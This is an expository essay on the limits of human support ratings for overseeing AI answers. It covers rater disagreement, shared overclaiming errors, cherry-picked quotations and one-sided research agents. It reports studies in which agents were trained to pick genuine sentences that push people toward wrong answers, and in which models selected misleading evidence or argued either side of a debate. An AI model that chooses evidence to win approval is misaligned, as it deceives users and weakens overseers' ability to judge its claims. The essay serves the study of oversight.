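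People can disagree more when they see more of the surrounding text. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed raters pairs that differed by one word, either as words alone, in whole sentences or in a full paragraph. The variance of the ratings, on a standardised scale, rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, raters agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking until they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, after which one group decided that the two were incompatible. Fatigue may explain part of the increase, since paragraphs take more effort to read. The researchers also measured how far raters split into camps, and this rose between words and sentences but hardly changed between sentences and paragraphs, which is consistent with fatigue. Either way, an overseer who gives raters longer quotations may not get more agreement.

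Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, went further and collected 100 labels per pair. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 3,113 pairs from two popular collections, SNLI and MNLI. They picked pairs on which only three of the five original raters had agreed. To screen the new raters, they gave applicants an entry test of five easy examples, which about 40% failed, and blocked others who later did badly on test items mixed in with the real ones.

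With 100 labels, the most common answer changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. But these pairs were the hard cases, and the changes affect only 4% and 5% of the full development sets, which have about 10,000 pairs each.

One SNLI passage describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached, and the claim is that the person is "falling to safety with the parachute". Three of the five original raters chose entailment and two chose neutral, while 100 new raters split evenly between the two. Both answers make sense, since parachutes are for bringing people down safely, but the passage doesn't mention any danger or even a fall. With raters split this evenly, the majority label depends on who is asked, and either label is equally likely to win.

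Another passage describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the claim is that she is listening to music. The original vote was again three to two for entailment, but 93 of the 100 new raters chose neutral. If every rater had a 7% chance of choosing entailment, three or more out of five would do so only about 0.3% of the time. Luck can produce a few such cases among 10,000 pairs, but the new raters, who had all passed the screening, may also have read more strictly than the old ones. An overseer with five ratings would have approved the claim, with no way to know how unusual that verdict was.

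### Ten causes, and which of them matter

In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) searched 450 of the MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI by hand for anything that could lead readers to different answers. They found ten causes, of which five come from uncertainty about what the text means, three from gaps in the instructions, and two from raters' habits.

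| Cause | Passage → claim | Entailment / neutral / contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| **Uncertain meaning** | | |
| A word's meaning or scope | Technological advances come in waves → advances in electronics do | 82 / 17 / 1 |
| A hint that goes beyond the literal meaning | A park got Corbett's name after India's independence → it "used to be" named after him | 36 / 34 / 30 |
| Something taken for granted | "What changed?" → "Nothing changed." | 4 / 76 / 20 |
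| A likely but uncertain inference | Sir James nods when someone calls a thing absurd → he thinks it absurd | 63 / 35 / 2 |
| Typos and fragments | "profit rather" → our profit has not been good | 3 / 90 / 7 |
| **Gaps in the instructions** | | |
| Whether two mentions refer to the same thing | Nur Jahan's father was prime minister → her husband was | 24 / 45 / 31 |
| The time at which the claim should hold | They cannot restrict a release's timing after it is issued → they cannot restrict it | 90 / 8 / 2 |
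| A question in place of a claim | "How did you get it?" → "How did you get your hands on this object?" | 45 / 52 / 3 |
| **Raters' habits** | | |
| Letting small additions pass | 58% of a company's beds lie empty → the same, "said the report" | 97 / 3 / 0 |
| Trusting shared wording | In the townsfolk's mouths it sounds convincing → they think it sounds convincing | 68 / 27 / 5 |

Uncertain inferences were the most common cause and alone accounted for 29% of the pairs that the researchers could classify in their first round. Word meanings accounted for 17%, and coreference (whether two mentions refer to the same thing) and small additions for about 12% each. A pair can also have several causes. For instance, the claim about the park depends on both the date at which one judges it and the hint in "used to".

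Some of this disagreement disappears from view when raters can choose only between "supported" and "unsupported". Nearly everyone would rate "Nothing changed" as unsupported, although they disagree about whether it contradicts the passage. Jiang and de Marneffe counted 604 ChaosNLI pairs on which no label got 60 votes. In 205 of these pairs, only neutral and contradiction got at least 20 votes each. In the other 399, about two-thirds, entailment and at least one other label did. So most of the serious disagreement about entailment would remain if raters had only two options.

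In *From Disagreement to Understanding*, Jayaweera and Dorr (2025) argue that much of the disagreement among raters is not error and that researchers should keep it. Most people would say that "John likes Mary" supports "John knows Mary," but a reader who imagines John admiring a celebrity from afar could reasonably disagree. They distinguish disagreement caused by ambiguity in the text, which reflects real differences in interpretation, from disagreement caused by gaps in the instructions, which better instructions can fix. They also point out that two raters can choose the same label while reading the text differently. If the claim is "John doesn't know Mary," one rater might answer "not supported" because the passage contradicts it and another because the passage leaves it open, and a two-valued rating would record both answers as agreement.

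Keeping every interpretation makes sense for studying how people read, but less sense for finding out what is true. A claim with two reasonable readings may be true on one and false on the other, which makes its truth label as unclear as its rating. It would be better to rewrite the claim, or have the model rewrite it, so that it has only one reasonable reading before anyone rates it.

Other disagreements are plain mistakes. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes an attempt to collect labels for sentences like "she began the book", in which the reader has to supply a missing action such as reading or writing. Raters disagreed a lot, but usually only one label was correct, so treating both answers as legitimate would have been wrong. The researchers thought raters disagreed because it is hard to imagine a scenario other than the first one that comes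 to mind.

An overseer can't tell from the spread of votes alone whether a disagreement comes from errors or from legitimate differences in reading. To separate the two, Weber-Genzel and colleagues created VariErr in 2024, a dataset for which annotators explained each label and later judged whether the explanations, including their own, made sense. A label that nobody can defend is probably an error, and one with a sound explanation is probably a legitimate reading. This method takes much more work per claim than an ordinary rating. Jayaweera and Dorr say there is still no established way to separate ambiguity in the text from unclear instructions and raters' habits.

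### Measuring agreement with kappa

Researchers usually report how well raters agree, but the plain percentage can mislead. Two raters who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the evidence. A statistic called kappa corrects for this. If *o* is the share of claims on which two raters agree, and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each of them approves, then

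κ = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Two pairs of raters can agree on the same percentage of claims but have very different values of kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters each approve 90 of 100 claims, and both approve 85 and both reject 5, so they agree on 90. Expected chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, which gives a kappa of 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. If two other raters also agree on 90 claims but each approve only 50, expected chance agreement is 50% and their kappa is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80.

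Studies report different levels of agreement between raters. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, built a system that first selects snippets from its sources and then writes each sentence from them. For 101 of these sentences, three workers each judged whether the evidence fully supported the sentence. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.37, which counts as "fair" by a common rule of thumb. Rashkin and colleagues reported much higher agreement, with Krippendorff's alpha, a close relative of kappa, at 0.69 for summaries, 0.74 for descriptions of tables, and 0.76 and 0.79 for two sets of conversational answers.

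The raters in the two projects may have differed less than these numbers suggest. Slobodkin and colleagues' workers approved between 80% and 94% of sentences, depending on the system and the task. If they approved about 88% of the 101 sentences, chance agreement would be 79%, and a kappa of 0.37 would mean that roughly 87% of pairs of ratings agreed. Rashkin and colleagues report 88% to 92% agreement. They deliberately included weak systems, such as one that answered without seeing the document, so their annotators saw many more unsupported answers and were less likely to agree by chance.

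The low kappa is still informative because it reflects how little raters agree about the rare claims that fail. In the example with 90 approvals each, each rater rejects ten claims, but only five of these are the same. Overseers usually care most about the rejections, so 90% agreement would falsely reassure them.

Partial support probably explains some of the disagreement. In one task, Slobodkin and colleagues' workers marked 109 sentences as unsupported. About 42% of these had partial support, and the missing detail was often right next to the selected snippet in the source. The researchers later merged the workers' five options into two, counting partial support as a failure and evidence that both supported and refuted a sentence as a success. The second choice seems odd if the goal is to find out what is true.

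### What a majority vote fixes

Asking several people does reduce random mistakes. Suppose that each rater is right 80% of the time and that their mistakes are independent. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five raters, this rises to 94.2%. But if all three raters make their mistakes on the same claims, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single rater, and the overseer pays three times as much for the same verdicts.

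Taking a majority vote among real raters improves accuracy, but less than it would if their errors were independent. In the study by Jain and colleagues, it raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. Three independent raters of that quality would have reached about 84.5%, and a larger independent panel would have done better still. The gain was probably smaller because some sentences were hard for everyone.

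When more than half of the raters get a claim wrong, adding voters to a majority vote makes the wrong verdict more likely. In ChaosNLI, 82 of 100 raters accepted the inference from technological advances to advances in electronics, although some technology has nothing to do with electronics. A majority of three raters drawn from that group would accept it 91% of the time. For the claim that added "said the report", the rate rises from 97% with one rater to 99.7% with a majority of three. An overseer who looks for problems by checking where raters disagree would never look at that claim.

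### Overclaiming as a shared mistake

Both examples are overclaims, claims that go somewhat further than the evidence. Overclaims are a plausible source of shared mistakes because most of the claim is in the passage. The reader recognises the main point and has little reason to stop at an extra word.

The best evidence comes from Jiang and de Marneffe's examples of small additions. Whether raters noticed an addition depended heavily on what it was and where it stood:

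- **"Said the report".** When the claim added these words at the end, 97 of 100 raters accepted it.
- **"American".** When "current history" became "current American history", 32 accepted it.
- **"All year round".** When the claim added that visitors could hire windsurfing equipment all year round, only 7 accepted it.

Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that people overlook an addition more easily when it is not part of the sentence's main point. "All year round" changes what the whole sentence asserts, while "said the report" looks like a formality. This is a problem for support ratings because a model can add an invented source, date or qualification to an otherwise sound sentence in the same way. The ChaosNLI raters weren't especially careless, since they had passed the screening and the instructions defined entailment as "definitely correct".

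Shared wording has a similar effect. In the example about the townsfolk, the passage describes how something sounds when they say it, and the claim is about what they think. The two sentences use nearly the same words, and 68 of 100 raters accepted the claim. (Models trained on such labels can pick up the same habit.)

These single examples can't show how often raters miss overclaims in general. At least 80 of 100 raters agreed on a label for about a quarter of the 51 pairs with small additions, the highest share for any of the ten causes. But sometimes they agreed on the strict answer, as with the windsurfing equipment. The ChaosNLI raters also spent a median of only about 13 seconds on each MNLI pair, while people who rate support for a living take longer and get more training. Rashkin and colleagues' annotators did catch an answer that dated the musical *Carousel* to 1945 when the passage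 had no date.

Even so, trained annotators seem to share a tendency to be too lenient. Two of the researchers on that project rated 50 examples from each of two tasks and agreed on a verdict for every example. On conversational answers, the annotators agreed with one another 89% of the time but with the researchers only 78% of the time (an alpha of 0.76 compared with 0.54). On summaries, the figures were 89% and 86%. Most of the disagreements involved vague evidence or vague answers, which the researchers tended to judge more strictly than the annotators did. Because the samples were small and the researchers had helped to write the rules, these results are better evidence of a difference in standards than of how often annotators make mistakes.

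The most striking gap was on the preliminary question of whether a summary made sense without its source. The annotators' alpha was 0.46 among themselves and −0.04 with the experts, so they shared some standard, but it was unrelated to the one the experts used.

*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measures overstatement in machine-learning papers. Eight language models compared 10,641 claims from abstracts and introductions with the evidence in the rest of each paper, and scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). Two evaluators with PhD-level training rated 30 of the claims, and their ratings matched the automatic scores fairly well (alpha = 0.62). James and colleagues say overstated claims are rarely false outright, which is probably why a yes-or-no rating handles them poorly. When the models also saw comments from the paper's peer reviewers, 51% of the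 scores went up and 33% went down, with a tiny average increase (0.028), so expert criticism seems to make a judge slightly stricter. The study did not measure how often human raters overlook the same overstatements.

### Why high agreement is weak evidence of truth

Random disagreement makes ratings less accurate, but it usually does less damage than a mistake that all raters share. In the earlier example, raters approve 85% of true claims and 30% of false ones, and 70% of all claims are true, so 87% of approved claims are true. If these raters would otherwise give identical verdicts, but each independently recorded the opposite verdict on a random 10% of claims, each would approve 78% of true claims and 34% of false ones, and 84% of approved claims would be true. A majority vote of three raters would raise that to 86%.

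Members of a second team make no careless mistakes, but the same overclaims mislead all of them. They approve 85% of true claims and 50% of false ones, so 80% of the claims they approve are true. Voting doesn't help because they always agree. Kappa would be about 0.61 for the first team and 1 for the second, so an overseer who hired the team with higher agreement would get less accurate approvals.

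## True quotations that mislead because of what was left out

A rater who correctly reads an accurate quotation from a reliable source can still be misled if the quotation was picked to make a claim look good, because the evidence against the claim may be somewhere the rater never looks. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that GopherCite can select misleading evidence even from authoritative documents. This is probably partly because the model writes its answer first and then chooses a quotation to go with it. The search results can still shape the answer, since they are in its context throughout, but nothing in the format makes the model look for a passage that counts against the answer.

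### The same quotation can be strong or weak evidence

Most passages only make a claim more likely, so other evidence can outweigh them. The resulting rule, which Rudolf Carnap stated in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), is that people who want to know how far the evidence confirms a hypothesis must use all the evidence they have. Philosophers call this the requirement of total evidence.

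Carl Hempel's *Inductive Inconsistencies* (1960) shows how true evidence can mislead when other evidence is left out. In his example, Petersen is a Swede, and fewer than 2% of Swedes are Roman Catholics, so he is almost certainly not a Catholic. But Petersen has also made a pilgrimage to Lourdes, and more than 98% of people who do that are Catholics, so he almost certainly is one. Both arguments have true premises and look strong on their own. A rater who saw only the sentence about Swedes would approve the claim that Petersen is not a Catholic, without misreading anything.

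The total evidence also includes how the quotation reached the rater. Suppose that a study supports a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 10% of the time. A rater who thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true sees one study, chosen at random, that supports it. The rater's belief should rise to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.89.

Now suppose that the model read ten independent studies and quoted one that supported the claim. If the claim is false, the chance that at least one study supports it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the claim is true, the chance is almost 100%. The rater's belief should therefore rise only to

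1 / (1 + 0.65) = 0.61.

The rater sees the same quotation in both cases. The more studies the model can choose from, the less the quotation is worth:

| Studies the model chose from | Chance of a supporting quotation if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief after seeing the quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| 3 | 99% | 27% | 79% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 65% | 61% |
| 30 | almost 100% | 96% | 51% |

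If a rater approves a claim whenever the quotation supports it, the middle columns show how often the rater approves true and false claims. Searching ten studies instead of one raises the approval rate for true claims from 80% to almost 100%, but raises the rate for false claims from 10% to 65%. An approval then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by about 1.5 instead of 8.

Real studies are seldom independent. Ten studies that share data or methods give a false claim fewer chances to appear supported than ten independent ones would, so the right degree of belief in the claim is between 61% and 89%. But a model can also choose among the passages within a study and adjust the wording of the claim, which creates more chances than the number of studies suggests.

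### When a sceptical reader can undo the selection

In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom analysed a seller who knows how good a product is. The seller can't lie, because buyers can verify whatever he tells them, but he can withhold information. If buyers assume the worst about anything he leaves out, a seller with mediocre news does better to reveal it than to let them think it is terrible. The same reasoning then applies to slightly worse news, and to each worse level after that, so the seller reveals everything.

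A rater could use the same reasoning if they knew that the model had read ten studies and could quote as many as it liked. If the model quoted only three, the rater could infer that the other seven did not support the claim, and their belief in the claim should fall to about 1%. The rater would learn as much as from reading all ten. If they approved a claim whenever at least five of the ten studies supported it, they would pass 99% of true claims and only 0.2% of false ones.

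Support ratings rarely meet these conditions. GopherCite shows one quotation per answer, so a claim with nine supporting studies looks the same as a claim with one. Raters also don't know how many documents the model considered, so they can't tell whether a quotation was picked from fifty documents or was the only relevant one available. The overseer may not know either, because research agents (systems that search the web and write long reports) often choose their evidence in ways nobody can audit afterwards, according to *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026). GopherCite's raters were also told to judge only what was on the screen, which gave them little room to suspect that something had been left out.

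Without this information, scepticism helps only a little. A rater who somehow knows that the model picked from ten studies can lower their belief in the claim from 89% to 61%, but must do the same for true and false claims. Their confidence is then right on average, but they still can't tell from the quotation which claims are false.

### Agents trained to convince

Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, measured how much a one-sided choice of quotation affects readers. They used RACE, a set of English exams for Chinese students that asks questions about passages. Each question has four possible answers, and teachers wrote the wrong ones to be plausible. The researchers trained a model to pick the sentence from the passage that would best convince a second model of an assigned answer. This training doesn't require anyone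 to know which answer is right. People then answered 100 of the questions after seeing only the chosen sentence.

| What people saw | Chose the agent's answer when it was right | Chose it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 52.5% | 15.8% |
| Sentence picked by the best agent | 74.6% | 31.1% |
| Sentence picked by a person | 75.1% | 30.4% |

Every sentence the agent chose was a genuine quotation, but its choices nearly doubled how often people picked a wrong answer. The agent was about as persuasive as people who had looked for the strongest supporting sentence.

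These figures also show how reliable an approval was. The researchers assigned the agent each of the four answers in turn, so its answer was right a quarter of the time. When people who had seen its sentence chose its answer, they were right about 44% of the time. With no sentence, people were right 52.5% of the time. So on these exams, agreement with a one-sided quotation was a worse sign of truth than an answer given without any evidence. The opposite was true on a second set of exams, which were based on dialogues and had three possible answers. There, people were right 43% of the time with no sentence and 51% of the time when they chose the agent's answer after seeing its sentence, even with the agent that was best at promoting wrong answers.

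Right answers were much easier to support than wrong ones, but the passages averaged only 18 sentences, so the agents had little to choose from. Even so, in one dialogue the agents found a sentence for each of the three answers that made the second model more than 99% confident in that answer. A model that searches the web has far more text to choose from, so it can probably support a false claim more easily.

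Perez and colleagues also showed people the sentences chosen for all four answers together. With the best agents, people answered 73% of the questions correctly after reading about three sentences, compared with 82% for people who read the whole passage. Choosing sentences only for their similarity to the question did almost as well (70%), so it probably mattered most that the selection did not favour one answer.

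### False claims that nobody has contradicted

An overseer who suspects that evidence was left out could have raters or a second model search for it. This works only if the evidence exists. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, argue that for many false claims no counter-evidence exists, at least until a fact-checker has written about them.

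The paper's main example is the claim that half a million sharks could die to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Before anyone checked the claim, no source had a reason to report that vaccine production would not kill sharks. Fact-checkers refuted it by tracing it to the assumption that the vaccines contained squalene, a substance that manufacturers can harvest from sharks. A document about the vaccines' ingredients is useful evidence only to someone who knows about this assumption, and a search based on the claim's wording might never find that document.

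Glockner and colleagues studied how the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes had dealt with 100 misleading or false claims. They set aside 25 that involved things like manipulated images. For the other 75, they identified the main method of refutation:

- **Evidence that contradicts the claim itself.** This was enough for 20 claims (27%).
- **Evidence against the reasoning behind the claim.** Fact-checkers needed this for 35 claims, including ones that misread a law or misdescribed a protest.
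- **An unreliable origin.** Fact-checkers traced 14 claims to sources such as satire.
- **No trustworthy support.** Fact-checkers rejected five claims because they could find no good evidence for them.

The remaining claim depended only on expert statements. Sorting claims by their main method takes some judgment, since fact-checkers often combine several methods. Fact-checkers also pick claims that are spreading and seem important, so the 27% is unlikely to hold for ordinary chatbot answers. It is more relevant to rumours and fresh controversies, where people have an incentive to publish support before anyone publishes a correction.

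The researchers then looked at web search results for another 100 false claims from MultiFC, a large fact-checking dataset. They chose claims for which an automatic filter had found no traces of published fact-checks. The results included supporting evidence for 40 of the claims, nearly all of it misinformation. Only 15 claims had counter-evidence that didn't come from a fact-check. A rater who searched for these claims would have found support more often than contradiction, so finding nothing against a new claim is weak evidence that it is true.

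### A label for cherry-picking

Some fact-checking datasets have a label for selective evidence. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations examined. Annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence, or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The last label applies to 6% to 8% of the claims, depending on the part of the dataset.

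It covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but leave out important context. The guidelines give the example "Alice has never lost an election", when Alice has only ever run unopposed. Unlike the claim in the case of the ten studies, this one is true. Raters would mark it as both supported and true, so a reader who concluded that Alice is popular with voters would get no warning from either rating.

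Schlichtkrull and colleagues measured agreement by having a second set of annotators find evidence and reach verdicts for 100 of the claims. The verdicts matched for about 71% of them, which gives a kappa of 0.619 if all four labels are treated as equally likely by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which takes into account how common each label is, was 0.503. Both figures cover all four labels together, and a typical sample of 100 would include only six or seven claims with the cherry-picking label, too few to show how well people agree about it. Agreement on new claims would probably be lower, because the dataset leaves out claims on which annotators still disagreed after two rounds.

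The cherry-picked label was very hard for software to predict. Working from the evidence that annotators had collected, the researchers' own system scored 0.74 on refuted claims but only 0.15 on cherry-picked ones. The scale runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The system flagged a claim as cherry-picked whenever some of the evidence seemed to support the claim and some seemed to refute it. It often mistook harmless context for refutation, so only about 10% of its flags were right.

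That system used a small model from 2018. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists newer systems that get up to 75.2% of verdicts right on AVeriTeC's development set. But overall accuracy can hide this weakness, because cherry-picked or conflicting claims make up only 7.6% of that set, and a system could reach 75% without recognising any of them.

### Research agents that read one side

Checking the citations in a research agent's report shows whether each source supports the sentence that cites it, but not whether the agent read a fair selection of sources. *DeepFact* makes a similar point about scientific claims, which one paper can support even when the field as a whole does not.

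In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 168 debate questions to commercial research agents and counted an answer as one-sided if it lacked either arguments for or arguments against. The share of one-sided answers ranged from 55% for OpenAI's GPT-5 agent to 95% for Microsoft's Copilot. The GPT-5 agent also had the lowest share of relevant statements unsupported by any listed source, at 12.5%. An overseer who checked only for support would have missed that more than half of its answers to the debate questions were one-sided.

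Some of this one-sidedness comes from the questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" But Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also found that the GPT-5 agent could argue either side of the same debate, depending on how they phrased the question. Two users with opposite assumptions could each get a well-cited report that confirms what they already believed. The tests date from August 2025, and newer agents may do better.

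The order of search results can have a similar effect. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a fixed collection of documents and changed only whether documents for or against a position came first. They scored each document from −1 (against) to 1 (for) and averaged the scores of the documents an agent read. On 36 debate topics, changing the order shifted the average by 0.58 for the first two documents that a public research agent read. On 200 questions from medical reviews, where other models read up to four documents, it shifted the average by 0.24.

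An agent's early reading also affected its later searches. By the fourth round, the public agent's queries differed between the two orders in 64% of the paired runs. These results don't show what the agents concluded, and a good agent might notice that its reading was lopsided.

Xiao and colleagues also tried to correct statistically for the selection. If the agent records how likely it was to open each document, an overseer can give more weight to those it was unlikely to open, as pollsters do with groups that seldom answer surveys. They combined this weighting with predictions of each document's score. On the debate topics, this reduced the average error in estimating the whole collection's score from 0.57 to 0.23. Most of the improvement came from the predictions, which gave an error of 0.24 on their own. On the medical questions, the combined method reduced the error by only 9% compared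 with averaging the scores of the documents read. The method also requires a complete list of the documents the agent could have read, which nobody has for the open web.

### Claims that no short quotation can settle

Even an honest model can't always find a quotation that settles a claim. The annotators for AVeriTeC split each claim into about 2.6 questions on average, and they copied only 53% of their answers from a source, although they had been told to prefer copying. They had to write most of the other answers in their own words or as a yes or no with an explanation.

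Claims that something never happened are especially hard to verify. The AVeriTeC guidelines recommend the verdict "not enough evidence" for the claim that Kenya's COVID-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence. A search found no earlier curfew, but records of one might not be online. The guidelines allow "Shakira is Canadian" to be refuted without a source that denies it, because so much information about her is available that a connection to Canada would almost certainly have turned up.

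The difference is how likely a search would be to find a counterexample if one existed. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 50% chance that there was no earlier curfew. If a search would find an earlier curfew 95% of the time, finding nothing should raise that probability to 95%. If it would find one only 20% of the time, the probability should rise only to 56%. A rater therefore needs to know where the model searched and how complete those records are. A quotation can't show this. At best, it shows that another writer also claimed the curfew was the first, and the rater would then need to know how thoroughly that writer had searched.

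Statistical claims often need counting or comparison. Glockner and colleagues cite Donald Trump's claim that nobody had illegal immigration on their mind until he raised it when announcing his run for president. Checking this means finding the date of the announcement and comparing how often people mentioned the subject before and after. A quotation from one earlier speech would refute the literal claim, but not the more reasonable reading that few people were talking about it. In other cases the numbers don't exist. A claim about illiteracy among Moroccan women seemed checkable against official statistics, but there were no comparable figures, and fact-checkers traced the claim to a decade-old report.

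A system that has to support every answer with a quotation is biased against true answers that nobody has written down, as with GopherCite's answer about Red Bull. Suppose a model has one true and one false candidate answer to each of 100 questions, and can find a convincing quotation for 60 of the true answers and, independently, for 30 of the false ones. Of the 30 questions where the false answer has a quotation, 40%, or 12, have none for the true answer. A system that always gives an answer with a quotation will get those 12 wrong, even if the model would have answered them correctly if it didn't need a quotation.

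*DRNOISE* (2026) describes a test that deliberately creates this situation. The correct answer follows from two separate chains of records, but no document states it. The researchers add one plausible document that directly states a false answer. They found that research agents did not consistently consult the records and act on them when this document was available. A rater who saw it would have a clear quotation for the false answer, but would need to reason from several documents to approve the true one.

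Overseers can reduce the bias by approving common knowledge without a quotation, as Nakano and colleagues did for WebGPT. This helps when the truth is widely known, as with soft drinks and wings, but not when it is obscure. Overseers can also let the system decline to answer. On factual questions, raters found 80% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported when it answered every question, and 90% when it declined the third of questions whose answers had the lowest predicted ratings. But a system that uses predicted ratings this way would tend to decline a question whose true answer has no good quotation, even if the model could give that answer.

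Models also need to learn when to decline. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, tested four fairly small models on 736 questions with retrieved documents, 128 of which the documents could not answer. Before training, no model scored above 0.43 out of 1 at declining the right questions. After the researchers trained the models to judge each document and describe any conflict between documents before answering, every model scored at least 0.82. These scores measure whether a model declines when its documents are insufficient, so a model would lose credit for answering correctly from its own knowledge in those cases.

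## When the source itself is wrong

A claim can be false even when the quotation supporting it is accurate, fairly chosen and correctly read, because the source itself can be wrong. If 10% of the sources were wrong, about 10% of the claims that perfectly careful raters approved would still be false.

### Ways a source can fail

Some sources contain mistakes, like the guidebook that misprints the year the subway opened. A second source helps only if its writer did not copy the first. Suppose each source gives the right year 90% of the time and otherwise gives one of ten wrong years at random. If two independent sources give the same year, it is right 99.9% of the time. If one copied the other, it is right only 90% of the time, and a rater who sees two matching quotations usually can't tell whether the sources are independent. Wikipedia's essay *Verifiable but not false* warns editors about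 early news reports because several major newspapers may carry the same error until later reports correct it.

Other sources were right when they appeared but have since gone out of date. A guidebook from 2000 supports the claim that two very tall towers stand at the World Trade Center in New York. The rater needs the guidebook's date to see the problem, and a short quotation seldom includes it. Slogans and novels cause a different kind of error because nobody meant the text literally, as with GopherCite's answers about Red Bull and *Fahrenheit 451*.

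A source can also present one side of a dispute as settled. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, editors should describe what each source says when reliable sources disagree. This makes individual sentences less likely to be false, since "Smith argues that the drug works" can be true even if the drug doesn't work. But a user who wanted to know whether the drug works learns only what Smith thinks.

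A journal can retract a paper, formally withdrawing it because of error or misconduct, but the text usually stays online and other papers go on citing it. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) cites an analysis by Hsiao and Schneider of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. Only 5.4% of the passages that cited a paper after its retraction mentioned the retraction. So a model can quote a recent, respectable paper that repeats a withdrawn result, and a rater who read the whole paper would probably still get no warning. An error in a finding that nobody has tried to replicate is even harder to spot, because there is no retraction notice to look up.

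Finally, some people deliberately publish false pages, sometimes to influence what AI systems find. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested four chat assistants with web search on 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked. On the claims about the war in Ukraine, the assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three-quarters of which had ties to Russian propaganda outlets.

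### An encyclopedia built on support

Wikipedia is a useful test of whether support by sources can work as a standard, because it has relied on that standard for many years. Under its verifiability policy, editors may add a statement only if a reliable source has already published it, however sure they are that it is true. An older version of the policy read, "the threshold for inclusion is verifiability, not truth".

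The policy requires much more than a supporting quotation, though. Editors must consider the work, its author, the publication and the publisher, and judge whether the source suits the claim. A good newspaper, for example, is not a reliable source for medical claims. Self-published pages are mostly unacceptable. Surprising claims need several high-quality sources, and the editor who adds a statement must show that a source directly supports it. The policy also forbids editors to use Wikipedia articles as sources, because anyone can edit them, whereas GopherCite's instructions required raters to assume that Wikipedia is always correct.

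Popular articles also have many readers, one of whom may know that a source is wrong. *Verifiable but not false* says that editors should leave out a known falsehood even if five reliable sources repeat it, and concedes that spotting one often takes expertise. Suppose 2% of readers know the right answer to some question. A single rater would catch a wrong source 2% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 200 readers knows better is 98%, and that reader can correct the article alone by producing a better source. A majority vote among raters makes a correction less likely. In a panel of three, at least one rater knows better about 6% of the time, but two or more do, and so can win the vote, only about 0.1% of the time.

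Wikipedia editors also correct sources over time. Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, examined a decade of edits and found that the share of references to prohibited sources stayed below 1%. Editors removed unreliable sources more than three times as fast once the community had put them on its list of frequently disputed sources. New editors who had worked on an article on the same day as an experienced editor were more likely to avoid such sources later. However, the 1% figure covers only the 54 websites in the two worst categories of the 356-site list, so it would miss a reference to an obscure bad site.

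Correction is much slower when a problem attracts little attention. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) found that problematic citations of retracted papers stayed in articles for a median of 1,344 days, or more than three and a half years, even though the retractions were public and official.

### How well Wikipedia's claims match its sources

In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) measured how far Wikipedia meets its own standard. They took 1,485 biographies and split the sentences into short claims. They then used a language model (GPT-4o-mini) to check whether claims in an article's introduction were supported by the rest of the article, and whether cited claims in the main text were supported by those cited sources that anyone can read online.

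The model found no support for 26.5% of the claims in the main text and 19.3% of those in the introductions. Most introduction claims (82%) could not be traced through the article to an outside source, because the supporting sentences had no citations.

These figures don't mean that a quarter of the claims are false. Many articles rely on printed books or paywalled pages, which the researchers left out, and some of the unsupported introduction claims were dates and places of birth. Editors also often put one citation at the end of a paragraph to cover it all. The labels are uncertain too. On 160 test claims, GPT-4o-mini's labels agreed with the researchers' about as well as the researchers' agreed with each other, but that agreement was only moderate (an alpha of 0.54).

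Wikipedia is a weaker precedent for support ratings than it first appears. Its articles would often fail a strict support check, so whatever accuracy they have must come partly from editors' own knowledge, offline sources and years of correction. Support ratings share Wikipedia's requirement that a source support each claim, but they lack most of these other safeguards because usually one person reads a single passage once.

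### How often AI systems cite weak sources

In the study by Malaviya and colleagues, 51% of medical claims lacked a reliable source. That figure may overstate the problem, because the experts could also call a source "somewhat reliable". The result also depended on where a system searched. Systems that used a fixed copy of part of the web cited less reliable sources than those that used Google, and one answer about breast cancer relied on a blog comment.

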